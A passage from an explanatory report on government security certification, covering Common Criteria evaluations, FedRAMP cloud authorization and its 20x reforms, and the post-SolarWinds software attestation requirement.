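| EAL6 | Semiformal, verified design; resistance to attackers of high ability | 0 |
| EAL7 | Formal design; all of the vendor's test results independently confirmed | 2 |

All but five of the products were at EAL4 or below, the levels that member countries recognized from one another.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, concludes that even an EAL7 rating gives a buyer no useful information unless the buyer knows which requirements it refers to. He gives the example of a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black. A vendor could write one that very reliably paints the screen red and get it certified at EAL4.

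The vendor's choice of evaluation boundary matters as much. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of failed and stalled evaluations, describes security targets so narrow that the certificate leaves out the parts of the product customers rely on. A vendor can also assign a security function to the environment. If the security target states that the customer's own directory service will handle logins, the evaluation assumes that logins work and nobody tests them. Patel writes that each such choice may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the evaluation with little substance.

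*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) gives an example from FIPS 140, a related American standard for cryptographic equipment. IBM's 4758, a device in which banks store cryptographic keys, reached the standard's highest level. It had layers of tamper-detecting mesh and sensors for temperature and X-rays. The evaluation did not cover the IBM software that decided which operations a user could perform. In 2001 Bond published an attack that used a flaw in that software to extract the most sensitive keys without touching the hardware. The attacker had the device generate two short keys and found their values by trying every possibility, which took two days. The attacker then joined them into a long key that the device would trust to encrypt all the others.

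### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, with an added requirement for a systematic process to fix flaws. Microsoft (2002) said this was the highest level any operating system had yet achieved for such a broad set of "real world scenarios". The company described the evaluation as independent validation of the system's security features and said it had sought the evaluation for its customers' benefit.

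The requirements came from the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the NSA had derived from class C2 of the Orange Book and first called the C2 Protection Profile. The 1999 profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft paid for closer scrutiny than it needed to, but the functions evaluated were equivalent to those of C2.

The profile has no list of threats. The NSA wrote that it suited a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It was not meant for circumstances in which hostile and well-funded attackers were determined to get in. A product that met the profile would be effective only under these conditions:

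- Users cooperate, and the environment is benign.
- Administrators are competent, are neither careless nor hostile, and follow the manual.
- Every other system that the computer communicates with is under the same management and obeys the same security policy.
- The hardware and its connections to other devices are inside controlled premises.

An office network with no outside connection could meet these conditions, but a web server could not, because it exchanges data with strangers' machines. Shapiro's paraphrase was that customers should not connect the system to the internet, run e-mail, or install software from any developer they did not trust completely.

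The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the American scheme. Its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) places slightly less trust in users. NIAP expected that some users might try to exceed their permissions, but still assumed that all were authorized for the level of information on the system. The certificate covered three editions of Windows 2000 with one service pack and one further fix.

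Shapiro, who was developing a rival operating system, also objected to EAL4 itself, comparing it to an accounting audit that checks whether the paperwork is there but never whether the numbers are right. That comparison is too harsh, because the contractor SAIC's laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five different configurations and wrote further tests for areas it thought the suite covered badly. But the tests were designed to show that the security functions worked as described, not to attack the system as an outsider would. Shapiro conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix systems were no better in this respect.

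Two disputes arose over whether Windows met the profile. The profile listed two ways to manage audit records: filter events before recording them, or record everything and search afterwards. Windows offered only the second. NIAP ruled that the profile was meant to let vendors choose, but that the document's format could not express "either/or".

The other dispute concerned a requirement to test the underlying machine on which the security software depends. Microsoft and the laboratory it was paying argued that the requirement did not apply, because Microsoft had defined the product to include the hardware, so there was no separate machine underneath. NIAP agreed after considerable discussion. Both rulings favored the vendor, whereas the Orange Book's official interpretations had nearly always added requirements.

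### A mandate for national security systems

Microsoft had a commercial reason to want the certificate in 2002. NSTISSP No. 11, an interagency policy issued in January 2000, took effect on July 1, 2002. It applied to national security systems, which hold classified information or serve intelligence, command or weapons functions. Agencies buying commercial off-the-shelf security products, or other products with security features, for these systems had to choose ones evaluated under the Common Criteria or, for cryptography, under FIPS 140.

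The policy exempted anything bought before that date. Agencies could also defer compliance case by case if evaluated products did not cover what they needed or lacked the latest technology. The mandate did not cover other federal systems, though ten agencies told GAO they used evaluated products for them anyway.

The mandate quickly increased the number of evaluated products. The American scheme had about 20 in January 2002 and 127 by February 2006, with another 142 in evaluation. The Orange Book program had completed 76 evaluations in fifteen years.

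### GAO's review of 2006

GAO surveyed 24 federal agencies and interviewed vendors, laboratories and officials. Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported some benefit. Eleven said the list of evaluated products helped them decide what to buy, and nine said evaluation gave them thorough and accurate documentation. Ten of the 18 also had trouble buying such products. All ten said the versions on the list were not the most current, and seven said the list lacked products they needed.

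Each vendor negotiated the price of an evaluation with one of ten accredited laboratories. The price depended on the laboratory, the evaluation level, and how much of the product the evaluation covered. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, put the typical cost of certification at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the time at months or years. Laboratories told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could start. Vendors measured duration from the day they decided to seek a certificate to the day they received it, while laboratories measured it from the signing of the contract to the end of testing.

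Government staff were still a bottleneck because NIAP's validators reviewed the laboratories' results during each evaluation. In fiscal 2005 NIAP lost about ten validators, and replacements needed one to two years to become proficient. Meanwhile, five to seven products entered evaluation each month. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had founded NIAP with the NSA in 1997, had by then left all validation to the NSA.

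Nobody had measured whether evaluation made products more secure. NIAP officials said that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. One laboratory had found documentation errors in all 90 products it had evaluated. Six of seven vendors told GAO that evaluation had improved how they developed software. But NIAP had not systematically collected data on flaws and fixes, partly because of nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. The Defense Department accepted GAO's recommendation to collect this data and said it had started.

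Those figures would have shown how much evaluators found, but not how much they missed. Fixing two or three bugs would barely improve Ross Anderson's hypothetical product with a million bugs, though a flaw in a security function usually matters more than an average bug. GAO also reported that vendors did not have to fix everything the evaluators found. A vendor could instead exclude a faulty feature from the evaluation, leave it in the product, and still receive the certificate.

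### Who pays the laboratory

The Ware Report of 1970 recommended that experts test a system on behalf of the official responsible for running it. Under the Orange Book, the NSA did this work. Murdoch and colleagues argue that the Common Criteria introduced a clear conflict of interest, because a vendor who chooses the laboratory will prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Mutual recognition makes the problem worse, since member countries accept a certificate from the most lenient member on the same terms as one from the strictest.

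Shapiro told Route Fifty in 2007 that this was already happening, and that vendors turned down by one evaluator were "walking down the street" to another. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Neither named a case or said how many there were. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. That fits both accounts, but the laboratories had an interest in making the complaint.

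The schemes have two main safeguards. First, a government body issues the certificate, so a favorable report from the laboratory is not enough. In the Windows 2000 case, the validators joined the evaluation team's meetings and reviewed successive drafts of its report. Second, governments license the laboratories and can withdraw a license. NIST's accreditation program reviews the American laboratories every year, although accreditation recognizes competence and does not guarantee good work. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its license. If none had, laboratories probably did not worry much about losing theirs, though there would also have been no withdrawals if every laboratory had behaved well.

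The most vivid failure in this literature involves a payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300. Murdoch and his Cambridge colleagues showed that a criminal could capture customers' PINs from it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. The Cambridge team learned that the terminal had never received a Common Criteria certificate, although Patel calls it a certified device. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for a British banking association, which called it "Common Criteria evaluated", kept the laboratory's name secret and refused to release the report. No government body had taken part. The case is therefore weaker evidence against the certification schemes than it seems, and it better illustrates what a vendor-paid evaluation can miss when there is no official review or publication.

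Shapiro proposed making all the evaluation evidence public, including source code, so that customers could repeat the evaluation. Vendors of proprietary software would not accept that. Schemes publish the security target and a certification report, but the laboratory's detailed technical report stays confidential.

Vendors were unhappy with the system too. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, said his company treated certification as a formality. Paller thought a $10,000 test that took a few weeks would be worthwhile, but that a vendor asked to spend millions would do better to spend the money on the product. Audrey Dale, NIAP's director, replied that NIAP was trying to find a compromise between the government's need for security and vendors' need for money. She refused vendors' request to start evaluations earlier in development because NIAP wanted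 to examine a finished product.

### ROCA and the certificate data

Some products certified at high levels and under demanding assumptions have also failed. In October 2017, researchers, including several at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a cryptographic library from the German chipmaker Infineon. The library was used in smart cards and security chips, many of them in products certified at high levels. Patel notes that evaluators had claimed such chips could resist highly capable attackers.

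The flaw was in how the library generated keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and it is secure only if the primes are hard to recover from that product. To save time, Infineon's library built its primes with a formula instead of picking them freely. This left a pattern that anyone could detect in the public key and then use to find the primes. The researchers estimated that, at 2017 cloud prices, breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost less than $100 and a 2,048-bit key at most about $40,000. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on some 760,000 national identity cards.

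Estimating a failure rate takes more than one such flaw, however serious. Janovsky and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on ROCA, tried to measure the whole system. They collected records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates, along with more than 10,000 documents, and wrote software to match the certified products to entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. In samples they checked by hand, nearly 90 percent of the matches were correct. To reduce false matches, they accepted that the software would miss some affected products.

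Researchers found that certain security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is useful to people who write protection profiles, but it does not show that the requirements caused the difference. Vendors that accept demanding requirements may be more careful in general, and researchers report more flaws in products they study more. The data also cover only certified products, so they cannot show whether a certified product has fewer flaws than a similar uncertified one, which is the buyer's basic question.

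The study also found that certified products often contain other certified products, as a passport contains a chip, but the schemes record these links only in the text of thousands of PDF files. When researchers announce a flaw in a chip, it therefore takes buyers a lot of work to find out which certificates it affects.

### The retreat to narrow tests

From about 2005, some national schemes began to doubt that evaluations were working. According to Lipner, they eventually concluded that examining products in detail, with the design documents this required, had brought no benefit. They turned to profiles that specify security features and the tests for each.

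The United States went furthest when NIAP, in a statement of March 17, 2014, gave up broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems, like the one Windows 2000 had gone through, because it considered them not worth the cost. Evaluators would instead run tightly specified tests of particular features. That same year, the member countries lowered the limit on mutual recognition from EAL4 to EAL2, except for products that meet a profile the members wrote jointly.

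NIAP has since dropped the assurance levels. Under its current rule, called exact conformance, a security target must include every requirement in a NIAP-approved profile and no others. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria adopted this approach. Certification against NIAP's profiles is still a condition of sale for national security systems. More than thirty countries now belong to the recognition arrangement.

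Exact conformance deals with some of the weaknesses that the Windows case and GAO's review exposed. A vendor can no longer drop a required feature when it turns out to be faulty, and a procurement officer can compare two firewalls without reading their security targets. The tests can also catch false claims. In one of Patel's examples, a vendor lists twelve encryption options, and the evaluator tries each one and finds that only nine work.

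The drawback of this precision is that buyers get tests of security features but much less assurance about the rest of the product. Evaluators still look for vulnerabilities, but in these evaluations they do so by searching public sources for known flaws and trying to exploit them as an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment would. Even the prescribed tests cover some functions better than others, and the certificate does not show this difference. Evaluators can easily test how a device responds to incoming connections because they control the other end. Connections that the device starts are harder to test, and Patel sometimes had to copy testing tools onto the device to do it.

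A certificate also applies to one version in one configuration. When the vendor releases a security patch, the customer must either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. Schemes can extend certificates to minor updates, but the process takes longer than attackers need. The certified configuration is often described only in a supplement, and administrators can run a product for years without knowing that the supplement exists. Patel's account is based on experience at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and does not estimate how common any of these problems are.

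### Europe's successor scheme

The European Union has kept the graded approach. Its Common Criteria-based scheme, the EUCC, has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ mainly in how capable an attacker evaluators assume when they look for vulnerabilities. The EUCC became available to vendors on February 27, 2025 and replaced the member states' separate national schemes, although evaluations already under way in those schemes had until February 27, 2026 to finish. It is voluntary unless another law requires it.

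Vendors still choose and pay the laboratory. They cannot certify their own products, and a certification body needs special authorization from a national authority to issue certificates at the high assurance level. The EUCC requires more after certification than the older schemes do. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years, during which its holder must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyze how they affect the product. If the holder fails to deal with one properly, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

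## FedRAMP: one cloud security review for many agencies

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product that the customer installs. With a cloud service, the provider runs the software on its own machines, can change it at any time, and holds the agency's data there. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which OMB set up in 2011, therefore combines an authorization with monitoring for as long as agencies use the service.

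### Do once, use many times

In 2010 OMB began requiring agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible. At first each agency vetted services for itself, and agencies sometimes read the same federal security rules differently, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization. Under FedRAMP, one agency reviews a service against a common standard and other agencies reuse the results, though each agency still issues its own authorization. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the program.

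OMB made the program mandatory except for private clouds that serve a single organization inside federal facilities. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that use by the 24 largest agencies grew from 390 authorizations in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. By then FedRAMP had authorized 300 services, so these agencies averaged about five authorizations per service. Six agencies had 100 or more authorizations each, and 13 had fewer than 50.

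Agencies also used cloud services without the required FedRAMP authorization, and nine told OMB that they were doing so in the first quarter of fiscal 2023. GAO separately questioned officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Treasury, who said that some of the unauthorized services they had used met special needs and that others predated FedRAMP. GAO had recommended in 2019 that OMB monitor compliance, and in 2024 it found that OMB still wasn't doing so adequately.

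### The traditional route

A provider first works out the service's impact level, which depends on how much a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would harm an agency. The harm would be limited at the low level, serious at moderate, and severe or catastrophic at high. About three quarters of the authorizations in use in April 2023 were at the moderate level. The high level typically applies to law enforcement, emergency, financial and health systems.

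The level determines which security controls the provider must have. They come from Special Publication 800-53, a NIST catalog that covers such matters as access control, audit records and incident response. FedRAMP calls the traditional route "Rev5", after the catalog's fifth revision. It has six main steps:

1. The provider finds an agency that is willing to sponsor it. Some providers first pay for a readiness assessment to show potential sponsors that they are prepared.
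2. The provider writes a system security plan, which describes the controls it has or intends to add.
3. An accredited private firm tests the controls and reports the results. The provider chooses this assessor and pays it, as vendors do under the Common Criteria.
4. The provider draws up a schedule for fixing the weaknesses in the assessor's report.
5. The sponsoring agency reviews all these documents and asks for further fixes. If an official accepts the remaining risk, the agency issues an authorization to operate.
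6. FedRAMP's own office reviews the package, and may ask for more fixes before it lists the service as authorized.

The assessor then returns periodically, while the provider keeps reporting vulnerabilities and incidents. The official can authorize a service with a known weakness by accepting the weakness along with a date for its repair, whereas a single gap could keep a product out of an Orange Book class.

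Some providers used to be able to skip step 1. A board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA picked some services and authorized them itself. Other providers needed a sponsor.

Three of the 13 providers that GAO questioned had trouble with assessors. Two complained that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one of those two providers said a strict reading could raise its costs significantly. The third said it was hard to find an assessor that matched its priorities and budget, which suggests that providers shop around.

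### What authorization costs

GAO asked six agencies and 13 providers for their costs from 2020 to 2022. None had fully tracked them, so the figures in the table are estimates.

| Who paid | Services | Estimated cost per service |
|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 2 | $16,000 on average |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | $18,000 on average |
| Department of Health and Human Services, department level | 16 | $69,000 on average |
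| Department of Homeland Security | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | 27 | $380,000 on average |
| Treasury | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Eight cloud providers | Their own | $300,000 to $3.7 million |

The eight providers spent about $12.4 million in total, or an average of roughly $1.5 million each, several times what a sponsor typically spent. Their figures are hard to compare because one provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. At the 25 percent profit margin of the invented company in the first section, the small business would need $12 million of federal sales to recover its $3 million.

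GAO recommended that OMB make agencies track their costs consistently, and later closed the recommendation because it considered a 2024 OMB memorandum sufficient. Providers' costs, which are larger, remain unknown. The law requires FedRAMP to review the cost of independent assessments, but FedRAMP's January 2026 proposal, *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, acknowledged that the program had no insight into this. The proposal would have required providers and assessors to report the figures.

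Five weeks later, FedRAMP withdrew the idea in *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026). Commenters had objected that the contracts were private, and some warned that companies might falsify their figures. FedRAMP agreed that the demand was unreasonable and said it would rely on limited public information. The government therefore cannot tell whether its reforms lower assessment costs for providers, which is one of their aims.

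### Sponsors and government editions

A sponsor pays for a review that other agencies then use for free. Based on the VA's average cost per sponsorship, its 27 sponsorships cost about $10 million. An agency can avoid the cost of sponsoring a service by waiting for another agency to do it, so too few volunteer. Four of the providers in GAO's study, two of them small businesses, said it was hard to find a sponsor. Agencies had told them they wanted the service but not the cost of sponsoring it. Five of the six agencies said they lacked the money, staff or time.

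FedRAMP (2025) described the situation at the start of fiscal 2025 (October 2024) as a crisis. A new provider could expect the process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor at all. The joint board had also stopped work for nearly a year, so some providers lost a route they had already invested in.

This arrangement favors large vendors, because a company that already sells to an agency can ask it to sponsor the next product, and can spread the cost over more sales. A newcomer may need a federal customer to get authorized but be unable to win one without authorization. In July 2026, the VA tried to ease this problem by clarifying that a vendor can win a cloud contract there without already having a certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

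The requirements also pushed providers toward separate government editions, the second option for the hypothetical company in the first section. Eight of GAO's 13 providers said it was slow and costly to change services they had built for commercial customers. Four had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management inside a federal environment. FedRAMP found that nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused offering. It described these editions as less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial versions.

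Updates widened the gap because a provider needed approval for any significant change. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in 2023 that approval could take 4 to 12 months. The wait could also delay security improvements.

Private customers also gain little from federal demand if a provider puts its extra controls only in a separate government edition. California's green building rules, by contrast, worked partly because the same architects and contractors served public and private clients.

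### What authorization bought

Evidence that authorization makes data safer is thin. In an opinion survey for a GAO review published in 2019, almost half of the 24 agencies thought the program had improved the security of their data.

In the summer of 2023, hackers working for the Chinese state broke into email accounts on GCC, the cheaper of two editions of Microsoft's office software for government. They stole messages and data from the commerce secretary, the ambassador to China and other senior officials. FedRAMP had authorized GCC, but authorization does not guarantee that attackers will fail, and one intrusion cannot show how well the program works in general. Still, the White House's chief information security officer wanted an explanation from FedRAMP, and its interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded from their call that the program would be blamed for any breach of a service it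 had authorized.

FedRAMP was then reviewing GCC High, the edition for more sensitive data. ProPublica described that review in unusual detail in a 2026 investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020, after Microsoft's paid assessor and the department's own staff had examined it. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole suite, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. They never received the detail they wanted, even for that.

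John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the program, told ProPublica that there was no standard for such drawings and that FedRAMP kept finding something missing. The reviewers said that they had sent Microsoft a template and that Amazon and Google routinely provided the drawings.

According to a former reviewer, two successive assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism privately because it knew they might hesitate to put it in a report their client was paying for. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet and said it stood by its recommendation. Coalfire did not respond to questions. GSA said that payment by the provider creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors and that assessors should record problems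 as formal findings.

After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, Conrad ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft it would have to start again. The Justice Department, which by then depended on the service, sided with Microsoft at a meeting that December. A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team examined two of the suite's many services and found fundamental problems, including in how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

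FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. The team reasoned that a refusal would affect the many agencies already using the service, and that authorizing it with conditions offered more value. The program attached a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft rejects the criticism. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the vice president in charge of the product, calls the reporting flawed and the review "comprehensive and exhaustive". Lorimer points out that authorizations normally come with a plan for remaining problems and that auditors check the service every year. Microsoft also told ProPublica that it had met the conditions and that FedRAMP had never sent it the critical findings. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but said the program had made significant reforms since 2020.

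ProPublica did not report a break-in to GCC High, and missing diagrams do not prove that data was unprotected. But Microsoft's word "exhaustive" is hard to reconcile with a final review of two services. The written security plan that Microsoft gave the Justice Department also left out its use of engineers in China, which the department's rules did not allow. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about foreign engineers before 2020, but a department employee said officials learned of the practice from the press. Microsoft has since stopped using these engineers on government systems.

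The rules let agencies use a service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. GCC High meanwhile spread to other agencies and to defense contractors, which made it harder every month for FedRAMP to refuse authorization. FedRAMP could still ask questions, but Microsoft risked less and less by answering them incompletely.

### A statute, a memorandum and a cleared backlog

Congress put the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 2022, which also replaced the joint board with a new governing board and required GSA to automate security reviews. In July 2024, OMB rescinded the original policy with memorandum M-24-15. FedRAMP summarizes the memorandum's aims as a rapidly growing marketplace, more automation, and wider use of ordinary commercial services. The memorandum also required the program to let providers make changes without advance approval for each one.

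In passages that ProPublica quotes, the White House also asked for rigor, saying FedRAMP must be an expert program that can analyze and validate providers' claims, including those about how they encrypt data. With enough specialists, FedRAMP might have been able to grow and still review products in depth, but it soon had far fewer people. It lost more than 50 employees in fiscal 2025 and had 28 by September, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026*. GovWhitePapers reports that FedRAMP's budget fell from $22 million to $11 million. By early 2026 it was $10 million, the lowest in a decade.

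The number of authorizations nevertheless rose sharply. GovWhitePapers counts 49 in 2024. FedRAMP completed 144 in fiscal 2025, 131 through the traditional route and 13 through a pilot of a new one. By September 2025, final review took less than 30 days, down from more than a year.

Two things besides efficiency explain the jump. Nearly 90 services were already waiting for final review when the year began, which means many of the 144 had done most of the work earlier. FedRAMP's board also changed the purpose of the final review, deciding that reviewers should check whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk instead of trying to remove all risk themselves. GSA told ProPublica that judging whether a service is secure enough is not FedRAMP's job. This position is hard to reconcile with the expert validation called for in the 2024 memorandum.

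The number of certified services grew from a little over 350 in October 2024 to roughly 500 a year later. In July 2026 FedRAMP emailed every certified service's security contact to test whether they would reply. FedRAMP reports that 652 responded and 10 did not, which puts the total at about 660. The 10 had ignored repeated messages, and FedRAMP began the process of revoking their certifications.

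### How 20x works

GSA announced the new route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Unlike the traditional route, it requires no agency sponsor, uses largely automated evidence, and replaces written accounts of each control with "key security indicators."

An indicator describes a security result that the provider must demonstrate. For example, a rule might require administrators to use strong logins. Under the traditional route, a provider might describe its login policy in a paragraph, and an assessor might check a sample of accounts once a year. Under 20x, the provider could write a program that checks every administrator account's login settings each day and publishes the results in a form that agencies' software can read. The assessor would examine both the program and its output. An unofficial summary, *FedRAMP 20x Moderate Pilot active*, counts about 61 indicators at the moderate level, on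 themes such as network design, identity, logging and change management.

FedRAMP tried this on low-impact services first. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, providers sent in 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025, and FedRAMP finished reviewing 13 of them by the end of September. It has published counts of both 12 and 13 authorizations from that phase, so all or nearly all of the completed reviews ended in approval. The submissions ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". The largest group came from makers of compliance software, which the sponsor requirement had largely shut out.

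The second pilot, at the moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP had approved eight by late April. FedRAMP (2026) concluded that the indicators worked at this level too, and that clear context and machine-readable files made reviews much faster. It also reported that assessors were unsure how deeply and how widely to test. That uncertainty weakens the assurance a buyer gets from an independent assessment, no matter how good the provider's own data is.

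AI services had a priority route into this pilot. FedRAMP published criteria for them on August 18, 2025 and added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its priority list two weeks later, according to its public change log. One of its stated goals for the last quarter of 2025 was to support government-wide adoption of critical AI services. An approval covers the security of the cloud service around the model, but the indicator themes listed above do not address how the model itself behaves.

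### The position in late 2026

In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed its authorizations "certifications" and its impact levels "classes". "Certification" fits what the program now does, since an agency official still has to authorize the use of a certified service. In June FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened 20x to all providers and announced a single set of rules for both routes.

The table draws on a July post explaining the classes (FedRAMP, 2026) and on the counts in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026).

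| Class | Closest old level | 20x certifications, early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; replaces a "FedRAMP Ready" label | 7 |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilot, including Google's Gemini for Government; none under the full rules |
| C | Moderate | ChatGPT and more than a dozen others from the pilot; 1 under the full rules |
| D | High | None; FedRAMP planned a pilot for late 2026 |

Perplexity, which sells AI search, has the only service with a full Class C certification. Nearly 100 more products, some from Anthropic, had started the process. AI companies have been among the first to use the new route at the moderate level.

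Class A does the most to open the market to newcomers. A provider can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, a private audit of its security controls that it may already have paid for because many commercial customers ask for one. However, none of the participants in the first pilot wanted to reuse such reports. Once a provider has a federal customer, it has 12 months to start moving to a higher class.

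From August 10, 2026, providers on the traditional route that had lost their sponsor could also apply for a Class B or C certification without one. But the traditional route is closing. The new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, and FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* sets June 11, 2027 as the last day for new applications. In *Time for a Change* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects existing traditional certifications to end by the end of 2028.

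### Speed against depth

Former FedRAMP staff told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. Faster approval and fewer reviewers support this, but the older process is a poor benchmark. Reviewers asked questions about GCC High for five years without getting the diagrams, and agencies used the service throughout. A slow review can still be shallow if the provider controls the documents and the government cannot realistically reject the service.

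Automated evidence improves on a yearly inspection because it can cover every account or server and shows within a day or so when a control stops working. It also suits services that change constantly, where last year's documents may describe a system that no longer exists.

The weakness of this approach is that the provider writes its own security checks. Software that confirms that every listed server has its security updates will miss an unlisted server. An assessor or reviewer has to look beyond the reported results to notice the gap, as with a Common Criteria vendor who draws a narrow boundary around a product. FedRAMP's rules require the assessment to cover anything that can directly affect customers' information, but someone still has to verify that it does, and FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees in early 2026.

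More of this work now falls to agencies, which need staff to read the live data from providers. Several agencies had told GAO that they lacked the staff even to sponsor reviews. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO recommended that the State Department, the VA and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services.

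The best argument for 20x is therefore that it widens access. It removes the sponsor, accepts commercial evidence for entry, and should let agencies buy the same product as everyone else. It is unclear whether it also makes agencies safer. Comparing security incidents at services certified by each route would help answer that, but in November 2026 FedRAMP lacked good data even on how widely agencies used the pilot services. The new rules may eventually supply some of the missing data. They shorten the deadline for reporting certain incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

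## Secure software attestation: a signed form from every vendor

FedRAMP reviews a few hundred cloud services, but agencies buy software from many thousands of companies, and no assessor will examine most of it. OMB settled on a signed statement for all of this software, the easiest demand a buyer can make. Between June 2024 and January 2026, agencies had to collect a form on which a senior employee of the vendor declared that its developers followed a list of security practices.

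### SolarWinds and the order of May 2021

In 2019 attackers got into the system that SolarWinds, a Texas software company, used to turn its source code into finished products. In 2020 they hid a back door in updates to Orion, a program for monitoring networks. Customers installed the updates because they came from SolarWinds and carried its genuine digital signature. According to OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (2024), foreign adversaries were able to compromise the systems of thousands of customers.

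Testing Orion's security features would probably not have exposed the back door, because a program's logins and access controls can work normally even after someone has tampered with it. The weakness was in how the vendor built the product. To prevent a repeat, a buyer had to ask about the vendor's machines and practices, which are even harder to observe than the product.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, days after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. The order gave agencies more than 55 tasks. Its section on software said that commercial developers often focused too little on resisting attack and lacked adequate controls against tampering. It directed NIST to write guidance on secure development and OMB to make agencies comply with it.

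### From a framework to a duty

NIST's main response was the Secure Software Development Framework, a catalog of practices. Version 1.1 appeared in February 2022. The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organization, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. One practice is to separate and protect each environment in which developers write and build code. *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations*, a Commerce Department memorandum (Higgins and Bradley, 2024), lists the practices' aims: to reduce the number of vulnerabilities in released software, limit the damage from those that remain, and correct their root causes.

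The framework has no pass mark. NIST expected vendors to apply it according to risk, so two companies could follow it in good faith and do quite different things. Before agencies could require it for the software they use, someone had to choose a minimum.

In memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, ordered agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following the government's chosen practices, and to collect those attestations. The requirement covered operating systems, applications, cloud services, firmware and products that contain software. It applied to anything developed after September 14, 2022, and to older software once it received a major new version.

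The signed form was the minimum an agency could accept. An agency could require an outside assessment if the product was critical enough, and a vendor could submit one from a FedRAMP assessor instead of signing. Agencies could also ask for supporting evidence, such as a software bill of materials.

Young gave agencies 270 days to collect attestations for critical software, which roughly means software that runs with special privileges or controls access to data and networks, and a year for all other software. Purchasing officials doubted they could meet the deadlines. Joanne Woytek ran SEWP, a NASA contract through which agencies across the government buy technology. Nextgov's *NASA SEWP director echoes concerns over looming deadlines for software providers* (2023) reported that she told a conference the job was "not as simple as it sounds" and that the deadlines would need renegotiating.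 In Bloomberg Government's *Newest Software Cybersecurity Rule Draws Jeers from Agencies*, Woytek called the motive admirable but said the rule had to be made workable at scale.

OMB postponed the deadlines on June 9, 2023, two days before the one for critical software. A second memorandum from Young, M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023), gave agencies three months to collect attestations for critical software and six months for the rest, starting from the day OMB approved a standard form that CISA was still drafting.

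The update also stopped requiring agencies to collect attestations for proprietary software that anyone can download free, such as web browsers. Young explained that agencies cannot do without these products, but their users have no chance to negotiate with the producer. The exemption reflected the government's lack of bargaining power rather than a low level of risk, since browsers handle hostile material from the internet all day.

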